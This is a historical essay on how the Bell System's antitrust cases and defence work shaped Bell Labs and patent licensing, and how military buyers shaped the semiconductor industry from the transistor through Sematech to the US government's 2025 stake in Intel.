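Private shareholders owned the Bell System through American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), whereas the United States government owned the atomic plants that DuPont and Union Carbide ran. The government took control of the telephone network for only a year, in 1918–19. Western Electric made the system's equipment, and Bell Labs, created in 1925, did its research. Regulators tolerated Bell's near-monopoly and in return limited what it could charge. The Justice Department sued to break up the company in 1949 and again in 1974, and both times the Defense Department tried to protect it.

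### The bargain

Every local exchange operated under licence from Alexander Graham Bell's company until his basic patent expired in 1894. Thousands of independent exchanges then opened, and by 1907 they served nearly half of the country's telephones. AT&T bought many of the independents and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. It also took control of Western Union, the main telegraph company.

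In December 1913, facing an antitrust case, AT&T offered concessions in a letter from its vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, to the Attorney General. Under the Kingsbury Commitment, the company would sell its Western Union shares, connect independent exchanges to its long-distance lines and stop buying competing telephone companies without regulators' approval. *The AT&T Case* (Kauper, 2009) treats the commitment as the moment when the government accepted that telephones worked best as a regulated monopoly. The letter did not promise AT&T a monopoly, but in 1921 Congress let regulators exempt telephone mergers from antitrust law, and they approved nearly all of those AT&T proposed.

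The Communications Act of 1934 put interstate service under a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), while state commissions continued to regulate local rates. The Act's purposes included national defence and providing service "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States" (quoted in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, Biunno, 1981). It required charges to be reasonable, and the FCC could suspend a proposed rate increase, hold hearings and set the rate itself.

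AT&T called its side of the bargain "universal service". According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, the company charged more than cost for long-distance, city and business service to keep local, rural and home service cheap. It argued that this required a monopoly, because a competitor could take the profitable customers and leave AT&T with the rest.

Regulators seldom allowed a second company to serve the same area, which protected AT&T from competition even though no statute gave it an exclusive right to the business. AT&T's own rules also protected it. From 1911, it forbade customers to attach anything to its equipment without permission. It enforced this ban against the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep a conversation private, arguing that the cup distorted speech. The FCC sided with AT&T, but an appeals court later rejected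 the ban.

### How telephone bills paid for research

Bell Labs had two main sources of civilian funding. One was the fee that each local company paid AT&T under a "license contract" in return for continuous telephone research and other help. This fee had been 4.5 percent of revenue in 1918, though AT&T later lowered the rate. The other was Western Electric, which paid Bell Labs to design equipment and recovered the cost in its prices.

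Regulators generally let telephone companies recover their reasonable costs and earn a set return on their capital:

permitted revenue = operating costs + (permitted rate of return × capital invested)

Suppose a company had costs of $80 million and capital of $200 million, and regulators allowed it a 7 percent return on that capital. It could collect $94 million from its customers. If it spent another $2 million on research and regulators accepted the expense, it could collect $96 million. Customers therefore paid for the research whether or not it succeeded, so the company could afford projects that might take decades to pay off.

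The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* of 1974 put Bell Labs' telecommunications budget that year at more than $500 million. The Bell System had earned about $22 billion from telephone service the year before, so the budget equaled little more than two cents per dollar of that revenue. Because almost everyone used the same network, this small share supported the largest telecommunications laboratory in the country.

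In 1950 Bell Labs employed about 6,000 people, a third of them scientists and engineers. Its managers did not know which sciences would prove useful to telephones, so they supported many. Its researchers produced the transistor, information theory and the solar cell. The system also disadvantaged other inventors. An FCC investigation in the 1930s found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used fewer than half of them.

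### The 1949 suit and the company's defence work

On 14 January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric for monopolising telephone equipment. Holmes Baldridge, a government lawyer who had worked on the FCC's investigation, did much to bring about the case. History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* reports that he later described the complaint as largely a personal project. (The title misnames Western Electric.)

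Western Electric made more than 90 percent of the country's telephone equipment and sold most of it to its sister companies. The government wanted the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide it into three competitors. AT&T's companies would then have to buy equipment through competitive bidding, and Bell would have to license its patents.

If Western Electric overcharged, regulated telephone companies could pass the expense to their customers. It was uncertain whether Western Electric did overcharge. California's regulators had just found its prices 45 percent below the average of independent manufacturers. But its large, reliable orders should have kept its costs low, so the comparison could not show how much it would have charged if it had faced rivals of its own size.

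Four months after the suit began, President Truman asked AT&T to take over the Sandia laboratory in New Mexico, which turned Los Alamos's bomb designs into weapons that factories could produce. The University of California no longer wanted to run it. AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, told the Atomic Energy Commission that the government was trying to break up the same organisation it wanted to hire. Western Electric nevertheless took over Sandia in November 1949 without profit or fee, under terms similar to DuPont's one-dollar contract at Hanford.

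The company was also developing Nike, the Army's first guided anti-aircraft missile system. Bell Labs designed the system, Western Electric held the main contract and Douglas Aircraft built the missile. One radar tracked the enemy aircraft, another tracked the missile, and a ground computer calculated where the two should meet. In the mid-1950s the Army placed Nike batteries around American cities.

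The Defense Department had few other suppliers that could do the research, design and manufacturing under one management. This gave AT&T influence over a lawsuit unrelated to missiles or bombs.

### How AT&T settled the case

In February 1952, during the Korean War, Bell Labs' president, Mervin Kelly, asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to help get the antitrust suit against AT&T suspended. *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (Greene, 1982), the judge's opinion on the later break-up, states that the Attorney General refused, but *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) states that AT&T got the suspension. The court record contains no entry between the autumn of 1951 and April 1953, so the company got much of the delay it wanted, whether or not there was a formal suspension.

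AT&T tried again after Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953. On 27 June its general counsel, T. B. Price, met the new Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, during a conference at White Sulphur Springs, a resort in West Virginia. According to Price's memorandum, Brownell wanted some way "to get rid of the case" and suggested that the company look for practices it could give up with "no real injury" to its business. Price dated the memorandum March 1954, more than eight months after the conversation, and no matching note by Brownell has been found. But the government's later conduct fits Price's account.

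Soon after the meeting, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson sent Brownell a hand-delivered letter, drafted by AT&T, arguing that separating Western Electric from AT&T would break up an organisation essential to important defence projects and would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation". Brownell had already told Price that he wanted to end the case, so the letter probably gave him a respectable reason for doing so more than it changed his mind.

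In June 1954 AT&T sent the Justice Department a list of concessions it could accept. The only major one was to license its patents for reasonable royalties. Stanley Barnes, the head of the department's Antitrust Division, had said a month earlier that such licensing was "only good window dressing", because Western Electric was already too far ahead for competitors to catch up. But in December 1955 the department told AT&T that it would consider a settlement of the general kind the company had proposed.

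The Justice Department also asked the FCC whether regulation could deal with the problem. Bernard Strassburg, a lawyer at the agency, drafted a reply describing the FCC's powers over rates. He added that the FCC did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would have made them, and suggested that it lacked the resources to use its powers fully. The commissioners removed both passages. The agency told the department that it saw no need to separate Western Electric from AT&T.

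On 24 January 1956 a federal judge in New Jersey approved the consent decree after a brief hearing. Time reported that Barnes called it a "major compromise". AT&T kept Western Electric, but the decree was stricter than the company's list of 1954 because it made existing patents free and kept AT&T out of most other industries.

A House antitrust subcommittee under Emanuel Celler, a New York Democrat, then investigated the settlement. It uncovered Price's memorandum and found that AT&T had written the Wilson letter. Its 1959 report called the decree "devoid of merit" because Western Electric remained the Bell System's main supplier. Barnes replied that keeping AT&T in a regulated business was enough to prevent excessive prices. Strassburg's missing paragraphs weaken that defence, since the regulator privately doubted its ability to check those prices.

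### What the decree required

The decree dealt mainly with the company's patents and the businesses it could enter:

| Subject | Rule | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T's services | Regulated communications only | Work for the federal government, telephone directories and some related services |
| Western Electric's products | Only types of equipment that the Bell System used | Equipment for the government and its contractors, artificial larynxes and by-products of scrap |
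| Patents issued before the decree | Free licences to any applicant | General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already exchanged patents with Bell |
| Later patents | Licences to any applicant at a reasonable royalty | A few narrow categories |
| Technical information | Available to patent licensees for a reasonable charge | Foreign and foreign-controlled companies had no right to it |
| Buying other equipment makers | Forbidden | Purchases that the court approved |

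Western Electric also had to sell Westrex, its film-sound business, which had sales of $16 million in 1955 according to the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting. The exceptions for government work let the company keep Nike and Sandia. AT&T could not sell computers commercially, a restriction its managers did not consider very important at the time.

The decree did not oblige AT&T to fund research, although some accounts of Bell Labs claim that it did. Biunno's section-by-section summary of the decree contains no such duty. The decree allowed AT&T to experiment with new communications services but did not require it to. AT&T promised continuous research in its contracts with its own local companies, and regulated telephone rates made that research affordable. Its reported research spending stayed at about 0.5 percent of operating revenue from 1949 to 1960, though this figure may leave out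 parts of Bell Labs and Western Electric. The decree did affect what AT&T researched, because the company could no longer enter most other industries, and a growing share of its patents concerned communications.

### What happened when the patents became free

The decree opened 7,820 patents, about 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. About 58 percent of them were mainly useful outside telecommunications. Bell had previously charged licensees between 1 and 6 percent of the net selling price, with lower rates for companies that offered their own patents in exchange.

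Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect through patent citations. An inventor who builds on an earlier patent normally has to cite it, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. They compared each Bell patent with others from the same year and technical field that had received the same number of citations before 1949. They used only Bell patents published before the suit began, because the suit might have changed what the company chose to patent. This gave them 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 matched ones.

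Citations usually decline as patents age, and they did so in both groups. They declined less for Bell's patents. The estimates in the 2017 working paper imply these yearly citations by other companies for every 100 patents:

| Patents | 1949–54 | 1955–60 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Matched patents | 18.3 | 11.9 |
| Bell patents if they had declined as much as the matched ones | – | 11.5 |

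An increase from 11.5 to 13.5 is a rise of 17 percent. The rise began in 1955, a year before the decree, which makes sense because AT&T had offered to license its patents in 1954. Across all 7,820 patents, it amounts to about 940 extra citations. The economists valued the resulting inventions at up to $5.7 billion, but only by assuming that nobody would have made any of them without the free patents.

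Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70 percent of the increase. Their citations rose by 32 percent, compared with about 6 percent for everyone else. Large companies usually had patents of their own to trade with Bell, whereas a new company might have had only money to offer.

General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which the decree excluded from the free licences, did not begin citing Bell's patents more often. Nor did International Telephone and Telegraph, which already shared patents with Bell. This is good evidence that Bell's inventions did not simply become more useful to everyone around 1955. Bell itself built on its old patents slightly less than before, but the gain elsewhere was larger.

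The paper also found that patent applications rose by about 25 percent in narrow technical fields where Bell had a freed patent, compared with similar fields where it had none. This evidence is weaker because the gap began to widen in 1953, before AT&T made its offer. Bell may have held patents in fields that were about to grow anyway.

Almost none of the additional citations came from telecommunications. A new manufacturer could now use Bell's designs for free, but the largest customers still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other companies' telephones. A witness told Congress that permission to make a product was useless without anyone to sell it to. The published version of *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) also concludes that the decree produced a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

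The study shows that free patents brought little new invention to telephone equipment, but it cannot rule out a modest effect among young and small companies. For every 100 Bell patents, these companies' citations rose by 1.1 a year outside telecommunications and by 0.3 within it, though the second increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Without the decree, the expected figures would have been about 3.5 and 0.9, so the two increases are similar in percentage terms.

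### The transistor

Bell's most important patents of the period covered the transistor, which could amplify a signal or switch it on and off without a bulky, fragile vacuum tube. Bell Labs invented it in December 1947. The company showed it to the armed forces shortly before announcing it in June 1948, and they did not classify it.

Bell began licensing the transistor several years before the decree. In April 1952 it taught the manufacturing process at a nine-day course for 40 companies, each of which had paid $25,000 as an advance on royalties. Engineers learned details there that they could not have learned from a patent alone. The military had held a similar event for its contractors the year before, and it had good reason to want more than one supplier.

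Generous licensing also helped AT&T's legal position, because the 1949 suit accused it of refusing to share patents. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, called the suit one of the most important events for the commercial semiconductor industry. He said it encouraged Bell's liberal licensing, which helped companies such as Texas Instruments get started. Bell might have licensed the transistor widely anyway, since it wanted access to other companies' improvements. The 1956 decree then removed the royalties on the patents Bell already held.

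### A second suit

The decree left AT&T in control of both the telephone network and the main factory supplying it. By the late 1960s new companies wanted to enter both businesses. In 1968 the FCC struck down AT&T's ban on customers attaching their own equipment to the network, but AT&T then required them to use a protective device that only it supplied. In 1969 the FCC allowed MCI, a small company that sent calls by microwave radio, to offer private lines between Chicago and St Louis. MCI still needed AT&T's local exchanges to reach its customers, and AT&T resisted providing the connections.

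Kauper, who headed the Antitrust Division, thought the 1956 decree had made matters worse by keeping AT&T out of the computer business. FCC officials told him privately that AT&T was "unregulatable" and that only its own employees fully understood it. Even independent economists were hard to find, because so many worked with Bell Labs.

The government filed its second suit on 20 November 1974. Kauper had promised AT&T's lawyers a chance to argue their case before any decision. But when they met Attorney General William Saxbe that morning, he told them at once that he intended to sue. The Bell System then served about 82 percent of the country's telephones and carried at least part of more than 90 percent of interstate calls. The government again wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T, and now also wanted to separate long-distance service from the local companies.

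The trial began before Judge Harold Greene in January 1981, five days before Ronald Reagan became president. The outgoing antitrust chief had almost agreed to a settlement under which AT&T would give up Pacific Telephone, two smaller local companies and 40 percent of Western Electric. William Baxter, Reagan's choice for the post, rejected it. He thought AT&T could use its steady income from regulated local service to undercut competitors in other businesses.

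Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger publicly called for the case to be dropped. His department argued in a paper that breaking up AT&T would endanger military communications, and AT&T's lawyers put the paper into evidence. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige also wanted the case dropped, partly because he thought Congress should settle telephone policy. A group of cabinet departments that did not include the Justice Department recommended that Reagan order the case dismissed.

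Baxter refused to give way. The Federal Judicial Center reports that Attorney General William French Smith supported him to protect the department's independence. But Kauper recalled that Smith had withdrawn from the case because of a conflict of interest, and thought Smith would probably have dismissed it otherwise. Kauper's version is more convincing, because Smith had been a director of Pacific Telephone.

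On 11 September 1981 Greene refused AT&T's request to dismiss the case. He wrote that the government's evidence showed repeated violations of the antitrust laws, although AT&T could still try to refute it. The company's executives now expected to lose. They most wanted to keep Western Electric and Bell Labs, and to escape the 1956 decree so that AT&T could sell computers.

AT&T and the Justice Department announced a settlement on 8 January 1982. AT&T would give up the local service of its 22 operating companies and keep its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and the restrictions of 1956 would end. The parties tried to avoid a public review under the Tunney Act, a 1974 law on antitrust settlements, by presenting the agreement as a mere change to the old decree. Greene called their reasoning "disingenuous" at best and held the review. He received more than six hundred comments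 and required several changes before approving the settlement in August. On 1 January 1984 the local businesses became seven independent regional companies.

### Why the defence argument worked only once

The strength of the military's case only partly explains the different results. In 1953 Brownell wanted to end the suit, and the Defense Department gave him a reason. In 1981 Baxter wanted to continue, and only the president could readily overrule him. According to Kauper, most of the cabinet and probably Reagan himself favoured dismissal, but White House chief of staff James Baker feared the political cost. After Watergate, an order to drop a major case would have looked like interference with justice. It became still harder to defend once Greene had found the government's evidence convincing.

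The stage of each case also mattered. The 1949 suit never came to trial, so Brownell could settle it before the public had heard the evidence. By September 1981 the government had presented nearly a hundred witnesses in open court. The Celler subcommittee had also revealed what happened in the private negotiations over the 1949 suit, which made another easy settlement more embarrassing.

The two defence arguments concerned different parts of the company. In the 1950s the Pentagon wanted to keep Western Electric and Bell Labs together because they designed and built its weapons. In 1981 it mainly wanted a single organisation to keep managing the national network. The settlement kept Western Electric and Bell Labs together but broke up the unified network. As a limited substitute, it required the new local companies to provide one central contact for national security and emergencies.

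AT&T's preferences had changed too. In 1956 it accepted limits on its future businesses to keep the system together. By 1982 those limits were keeping it out of the computer business, and local telephone service was the part of the system it valued least. The government had enough control to force a choice on the company, but AT&T had considerable influence over which businesses it gave up and drew up much of the plan for dividing them.

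Bell Labs stayed with AT&T, but the settlement ended the contracts under which local telephone companies had helped pay for the laboratory's research. AT&T now had to fund the laboratory from long-distance service and equipment sales, where it faced growing competition.

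## Semiconductor firms and their military customers, 1952–2025

Bell Labs invented the transistor to improve the telephone network, but the armed forces were the largest early buyers. In 1952 they took nearly all of the 90,000 transistors that Western Electric made, according to a chapter by Andrew Butrica in Dick's *Historical Studies in the Societal Impact of Spaceflight* (2015). Bell then licensed the technology liberally, which brought in new manufacturers, including Texas Instruments in Dallas. In the early 1960s these firms sold nearly all their first integrated circuits, or chips, to the military and the space programme. By the late 1970s the firms had so many other customers that the Pentagon struggled to get the chips it wanted.

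### What missile designers were paying for

Before the integrated circuit, engineers built electronics from separate parts. A factory made hundreds of transistors at once on a thin slice of silicon, cut them apart and packaged each one. Its customers then wired them to resistors, capacitors and other components, mostly by hand. An integrated circuit keeps the parts together in one piece of silicon and connects them with metal strips laid over an insulating layer.

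A single missile could carry as many as 6,000 transistors, and its control equipment tens of thousands more. Every soldered joint was another place for the system to fail. Kreps (2026), in *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership*, describes two computers that Texas Instruments built for the Air Force to do the same work. One had 9,000 separate components and the other had 587 integrated circuits. Suppose that each part had one chance in 100,000 of failing during a flight, and that any failure would ruin the mission:

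chance of success = (1 − chance that one part fails)^(number of parts)

If a chip is as reliable as a single transistor, the first computer would fail in 8.6 percent of flights and the second in 0.6 percent. Early buyers could establish a chip's reliability only by long testing.

Weight mattered too, because a heavier guidance system meant a bigger rocket or a smaller warhead. Robert Noyce, one of the chip's two inventors, recalled in the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History* (1975) that in the missile age "transportation costs from here to Russia were very high". A television maker could not afford to pay more for a part just because it was small. Slomovic's *Anteing Up* (1988), a RAND Corporation paper, reports that in the mid-to-late 1950s the military already paid about twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers did.

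The armed forces had also paid for their own ways of making circuits. The Navy spent about $5 million on Project Tinkertoy, which automated circuit assembly but relied on vacuum tubes, which transistors were replacing. The Army spent $26 million, mainly at RCA, on stacks of tiny components called Micromodules. The Air Force backed "molecular electronics", an attempt to make a solid block of material function as a whole circuit without reproducing the circuit's separate parts. Westinghouse, a leading contractor for that programme, never made a profit on integrated circuits and had stopped producing them by 1970, according to Elektronik (1970).

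None of these programmes produced the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby joined Texas Instruments in 1958 to work on the Army's Micromodules, which he thought were a dead end. He had not yet earned any holiday, so he worked out his idea for the integrated circuit that summer while his colleagues were away. Kreps stresses that the Army funded the job Kilby had been hired to do, while Slomovic stresses that no government contract paid for the invention. Both points are true, and together they suggest that the military helped most by making clear that it would buy a good solution.

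### Texas Instruments and Fairchild

Kilby joined the parts of his first circuit with wires attached by hand, which would have been impractical for mass production. In 1959 Noyce designed a version that manufacturers could print in quantity. He worked at Fairchild Semiconductor, a California company that he and seven colleagues had founded two years earlier.

Texas Instruments took government money to develop its chips, including a $1.15 million Air Force contract to design and make silicon circuits for particular jobs. According to Texas Instruments' *Developing the first ICs to orbit Earth* (2021), by 1961 Kilby was working on three troubled government contracts: custom circuits for the Air Force's Minuteman nuclear missile, circuits for an Air Force computer and a difficult request from NASA. The company then won the main order for the guidance system of the Minuteman II, a new version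 of the missile.

Fairchild sold to the military, but Noyce limited its government research contracts. He said no military group had ever paid for more than 4 percent of the laboratory's research and development, mostly through special studies. Gordon Moore, who ran the laboratory, estimated that all government contracts made up about 5 percent of its effort in 1962, according to Berlin's *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968* (2001).

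Noyce thought researchers worked with more dedication on a product their own company intended to sell. He also thought the Air Force had backed the wrong idea in molecular electronics, and that a laboratory that depended on Air Force contracts would have had to pursue it. He expected commercial computers to become the main market and called the military a "stepping-stone", a customer that would pay high prices for chips until they were cheap enough for everyone else. Harry Sello, another Fairchild manager, told Berlin that the company accepted government projects only when the work would also help its commercial products.

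Noyce considered the Minuteman II order but in effect did not bid. The Air Force wanted unproven features on a schedule he thought Fairchild could not meet. He later said the order had tied up Texas Instruments for a couple of years and left the commercial market open to Fairchild.

Noyce was describing a rival, and Texas Instruments' military work does not seem to have done it lasting harm. In the industry rankings that Slomovic collected, it was the largest American semiconductor maker selling to outside customers in 1960 and 1965, and the largest such maker of integrated circuits in 1975 and 1980.

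Fairchild also owed more to military customers than the 4 percent suggests. Its first transistors were made of silicon, and silicon transistors then sold mainly to the military. When Fairchild supplied transistors for the original Minuteman, the company building the guidance system made Fairchild document its manufacturing processes and set up special high-reliability production lines. These practices were useful when Fairchild began to make chips.

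Fairchild Semiconductor's first chips went into the Apollo guidance computer, designed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Computer History Museum's *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* reports that an earlier design filled six refrigerator-sized cabinets. Eldon Hall, who led the project, had followed Texas Instruments' circuits, but their slow progress disappointed him and he looked at other manufacturers. In 1962 NASA announced that the computer would use integrated circuits. IBM, the semiconductor industry's largest private customer, decided against using them in its new System/360 computers.

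### Who bought the first chips

Most of the sales figures in Slomovic's paper come from a 1971 book by the economist John Tilton, who also estimated average prices:

| Year | All sales ($ million) | Sales to the federal government ($ million) | Government share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | $18.50 |
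| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | $2.33 |

The government kept buying more chips, but private purchases grew much faster. Dividing sales by price gives an output of about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. On average, the price fell by about a quarter each time annual output doubled, as manufacturers learned to make fewer defective chips. At Fairchild, early production of the more complicated circuits had yielded about one working chip for every two slices of silicon.

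Lower costs were one reason chip prices fell. Fairchild also cut its prices sharply in the mid-1960s, until customers could buy a chip for less than the separate parts it replaced. By 1965 it was selling a simple circuit for 99 cents. That November, Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) projected an average price of $1 by 1970. Military orders had paid for much of the early learning, but Fairchild also risked its own money on a civilian market that barely existed.

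Some popular accounts give the government a larger share. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) states that Apollo and Minuteman used more than 95 percent of the chips made in 1965. By Tilton's figures, the whole federal government bought 72 percent that year, and one common estimate is that Minuteman accounted for about a fifth of the chips sold. The paper's figure may be a misreading of Noyce's forecast, made in mid-1964, that all military and space customers together would buy more than 95 percent of that year's chips.

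FedTech's *How government helped spur microchip industry* (2018) repeats a documentary's claim that NASA was buying 60 percent of American chips by the mid-1960s. This is possible for 1963, when the industry made only about half a million chips, but very unlikely for 1965, when it made about 9.5 million. The Apollo programme built only about 75 guidance computers, with a few thousand chips in each.

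### How second sources spread know-how

Military buyers generally wanted a second source for an important chip, since one factory might be unable to fill a large order and a missile could stay in service long after a supplier no longer wanted to make its parts. The company that designed the chip therefore had to help a competitor produce it. This could mean handing over the circuit design, the patterned glass plates used to print it, and instructions not found in any patent. The second company could then use the skills it had gained to make its own products.

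Armstrong and Vickers had lobbied to keep their gun designs away from Coventry, but chip companies objected much less to sharing theirs. According to Slomovic, a small company with a new product often wanted a larger one to make it too, because customers were afraid to depend on a newcomer. A young company could also earn money by copying an established firm's chip under licence while it looked for buyers for its own. Engineers carried knowledge between firms as well, and so many left Fairchild to start rivals that people called the new companies "Fairchildren".

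Private buyers adopted the same rule. When IBM chose an Intel processor for its personal computer in 1981, it wanted a second supplier, and Intel licensed the design to Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). Intel refused to license its 386 processor, introduced in 1985, to AMD. By then, computer makers had invested so much in software for Intel's designs that Intel could be the only supplier.

### The Pentagon becomes a small customer

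The federal government bought 48 percent of all American semiconductors by value in 1960, 21 percent in 1970 and 12 percent in 1977. Its spending doubled over those seventeen years, from $258 million to $536 million, but the market grew more than eightfold. These figures cover companies that sold to others and leave out most of the chips that IBM and AT&T made for themselves, so the government's true share was smaller.

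Military orders were also awkward to fill. The chips had to survive radiation and extreme temperatures, pass special tests and stay in production for the life of a weapon, long after civilian customers had stopped buying them. In the 1960s high prices had made up for these demands. By the late 1970s the best engineers could earn their companies more by designing chips for computers, calculators and cars, and many new weapons contained chips that were years out of date.

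The Defense Department responded by setting up the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme in 1979. The first phase aimed for chips five times better than the best then in laboratories, and the second for another twentyfold improvement. In 1980 the department chose nine contractors for preliminary studies. It preferred companies that built military systems, because they seemed more likely to use the results, and encouraged them to work with chipmakers. Fairchild joined a team with Raytheon that did not reach the next phase. The field narrowed to six contractors and then to three: IBM, Honeywell, and a team of TRW and Motorola.

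Intel, which Noyce and Moore had founded after leaving Fairchild in 1968, refused from the start to join the Pentagon's Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme, and so did AMD. Both feared that security rules would stop them from selling what they developed. The Pentagon wanted to share the results widely among defence contractors but keep them out of commercial products, where the Soviet Union might copy them. The companies that joined had put in about $300 million of their own money and hoped to sell the technology commercially while keeping it from their rivals. IBM protected itself by combining its VHSIC work with proprietary technology that the Pentagon could not make it share.

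The cost of the VHSIC programme rose from an expected $200 million to nearly $1 billion. It produced working chips, but by 1988 only one system in service, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving new circuit cards that used them. Managers of other weapons programmes did not want to risk their budgets on expensive new parts. Meanwhile, Intel was preparing its 486 processor, which had more than a million transistors, without VHSIC money. Slomovic thought the programme had probably given American weapons a lead of several years over Soviet ones. If so, the Pentagon paid a high price for it, since commercial companies were already pursuing much of the same technology.

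### Fujitsu's offer for Fairchild

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies were taking the memory chip market, and Fairchild was losing money. Schlumberger, a French-American oil services company, had owned it since 1979. In October 1986 Schlumberger agreed to sell 80 percent of Fairchild to Fujitsu, a Japanese maker of computers and chips.

Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger opposed Schlumberger's sale of Fairchild to Fujitsu, as both had opposed the case against AT&T five years before. Weinberger worried about relying on a Japanese company for advanced military chips. Baldrige also resented Japan's reluctance to buy American supercomputers. The government never issued an order against the deal, though accounts often say that it blocked the sale. The president had no clear power to stop a friendly purchase on security grounds without declaring an emergency.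 Fujitsu and Schlumberger gave up in March 1987 under political pressure. National Semiconductor, run by the former Fairchild manager Charles Sporck, bought Fairchild later that year for about $122 million, well below the reported value of Fujitsu's offer.

The security argument was not very strong, because Fairchild already had a foreign owner and the Pentagon had other suppliers. But the dispute exposed a gap in the law, since the government had relied on persuasion to keep Fujitsu from buying Fairchild. In 1988 Congress passed the Exon–Florio amendment, which let the president forbid foreign takeovers that threatened national security.

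### Sematech

In the industry's early years, chip companies were happy to sell to Washington but otherwise wanted it to leave them alone. Japanese competition changed their minds, and in 1986 they obtained an agreement meant to stop Japanese companies from selling chips below cost. Memory chips then became scarce and expensive, which hurt American computer makers. The chip companies replied that the shortage occurred because the agreement was signed too late, after Japanese competition had driven American producers out of the market.

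The chipmakers also asked for help with manufacturing. Their trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, proposed a joint research company. A Pentagon advisory panel recommended something similar in early 1987, warning that American weapons would soon depend on foreign chips. Sematech began work in Austin, Texas, in 1988 with fourteen members, including Intel, IBM, AT&T, Texas Instruments and AMD. The Defense Department contributed $100 million a year. Slomovic put the members' share at $150 million, while most later accounts describe a roughly equal split. Sematech's first chief executive was Noyce, who had spent his career avoiding government research money.

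Industry observers worried that the Pentagon would direct Sematech's research, while officials worried that the results would not suit military needs. The industry mostly set the research agenda. Sematech first tried to develop shared production methods, but its members did not want to share their best methods with one another. It then concentrated on helping American suppliers improve the machines that all chipmakers bought. Small companies complained that the large members gained most, and three members had left by the end of 1993.

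American companies regained the largest share of the world chip market in 1993, and Sematech's supporters gave it much of the credit. The timing is weak evidence, because at the time Intel's processors were selling extremely well, Japan's economy was in trouble and South Korean companies were undercutting Japanese memory chips. In a 1996 study, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared members with other American chipmakers and estimated that membership had reduced the members' combined research spending by about $300 million a year, or 9 percent. They attributed the reduction to companies no longer duplicating one another's work.

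That saving weakens the case for a subsidy, because if the members saved more than the government contributed, they had good reason to pay for the whole project themselves. They did so after 1996, when federal funding ended at Sematech's request. Benefits to equipment makers or to chip companies outside the group might have justified some public money, but the study could not measure them.

### The CHIPS Act and the stake in Intel

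Over the next two decades many American companies stopped making their own chips and hired specialist manufacturers, above all the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. This was cheaper and usually produced better chips, but it left the Pentagon, which by then accounted for perhaps 1 or 2 percent of chip sales, with almost no power to keep factories in the United States. Chip shortages during the Covid-19 pandemic stopped car production. Kreps notes that many weapons still need older chips from secondary markets where counterfeits circulate.

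In August 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $39 billion for chip manufacturing in the United States. Recipients had to accept limits on expanding in China, and those with large awards had to share unexpectedly high profits with the government. In November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $7.86 billion for factories in four states, to be paid as it met agreed milestones. Intel had also won $3.2 billion to make chips securely for the Defense Department, a kind of work it had avoided in the VHSIC years.

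By August 2025 Intel had fallen behind its Taiwanese competitor and had few outside customers for its factories. On 7 August President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over past investments in Chinese companies. Tan met Trump four days later, and on 22 August Intel announced that the government would become a shareholder.

The government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million new Intel shares, a 9.9 percent stake. Of that sum, $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of the CHIPS award and the rest was the defence money. The price of $20.47 a share was about 17 percent below that day's closing price of $24.80, so the stake was worth almost $1.9 billion more than the government had agreed to pay. Existing shareholders bore the cost of that discount, and Intel would otherwise have received the money without issuing any shares.

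The government had promised to cast its tenth of the votes with the board on most matters, which made it harder for other shareholders to remove directors or force a sale.

Intel warned investors about this loss of influence and said that foreign governments might treat the company differently, a serious matter because it earned 76 percent of its revenue outside the United States. Republican senators including Rand Paul called the purchase a step towards socialism, while the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders supported it, arguing that taxpayers should share in profits they had helped to create. Some lawyers doubted that the CHIPS Act allowed officials to exchange grants for shares. Others pointed out that the government would own part of a company whose competitors it also regulated, taxed and bought from.

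Another objection was that the government had given up its power under the original award to withhold money if Intel failed to build its factories on schedule. The new agreement removed those milestones and let Intel have the $5.7 billion sooner, though the company still could not spend it on dividends or share buybacks. The government's shares did not oblige Intel to finish the factories.

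## Defence mergers, a locked phone, Google and Starlink, 1993–2023

By the 1990s the Pentagon was a minor customer for computer chips, but it was still the main buyer of American fighters, missiles and warships. When it cut its orders after the Cold War, the companies that made these weapons had few other customers, and many merged or sold their businesses. Apple, Google and SpaceX's Starlink internet service earned most of their money from customers other than the Pentagon. Between 2016 and 2022, each refused to do something wanted by the American government or a country it was arming.

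### The dinner at the Pentagon

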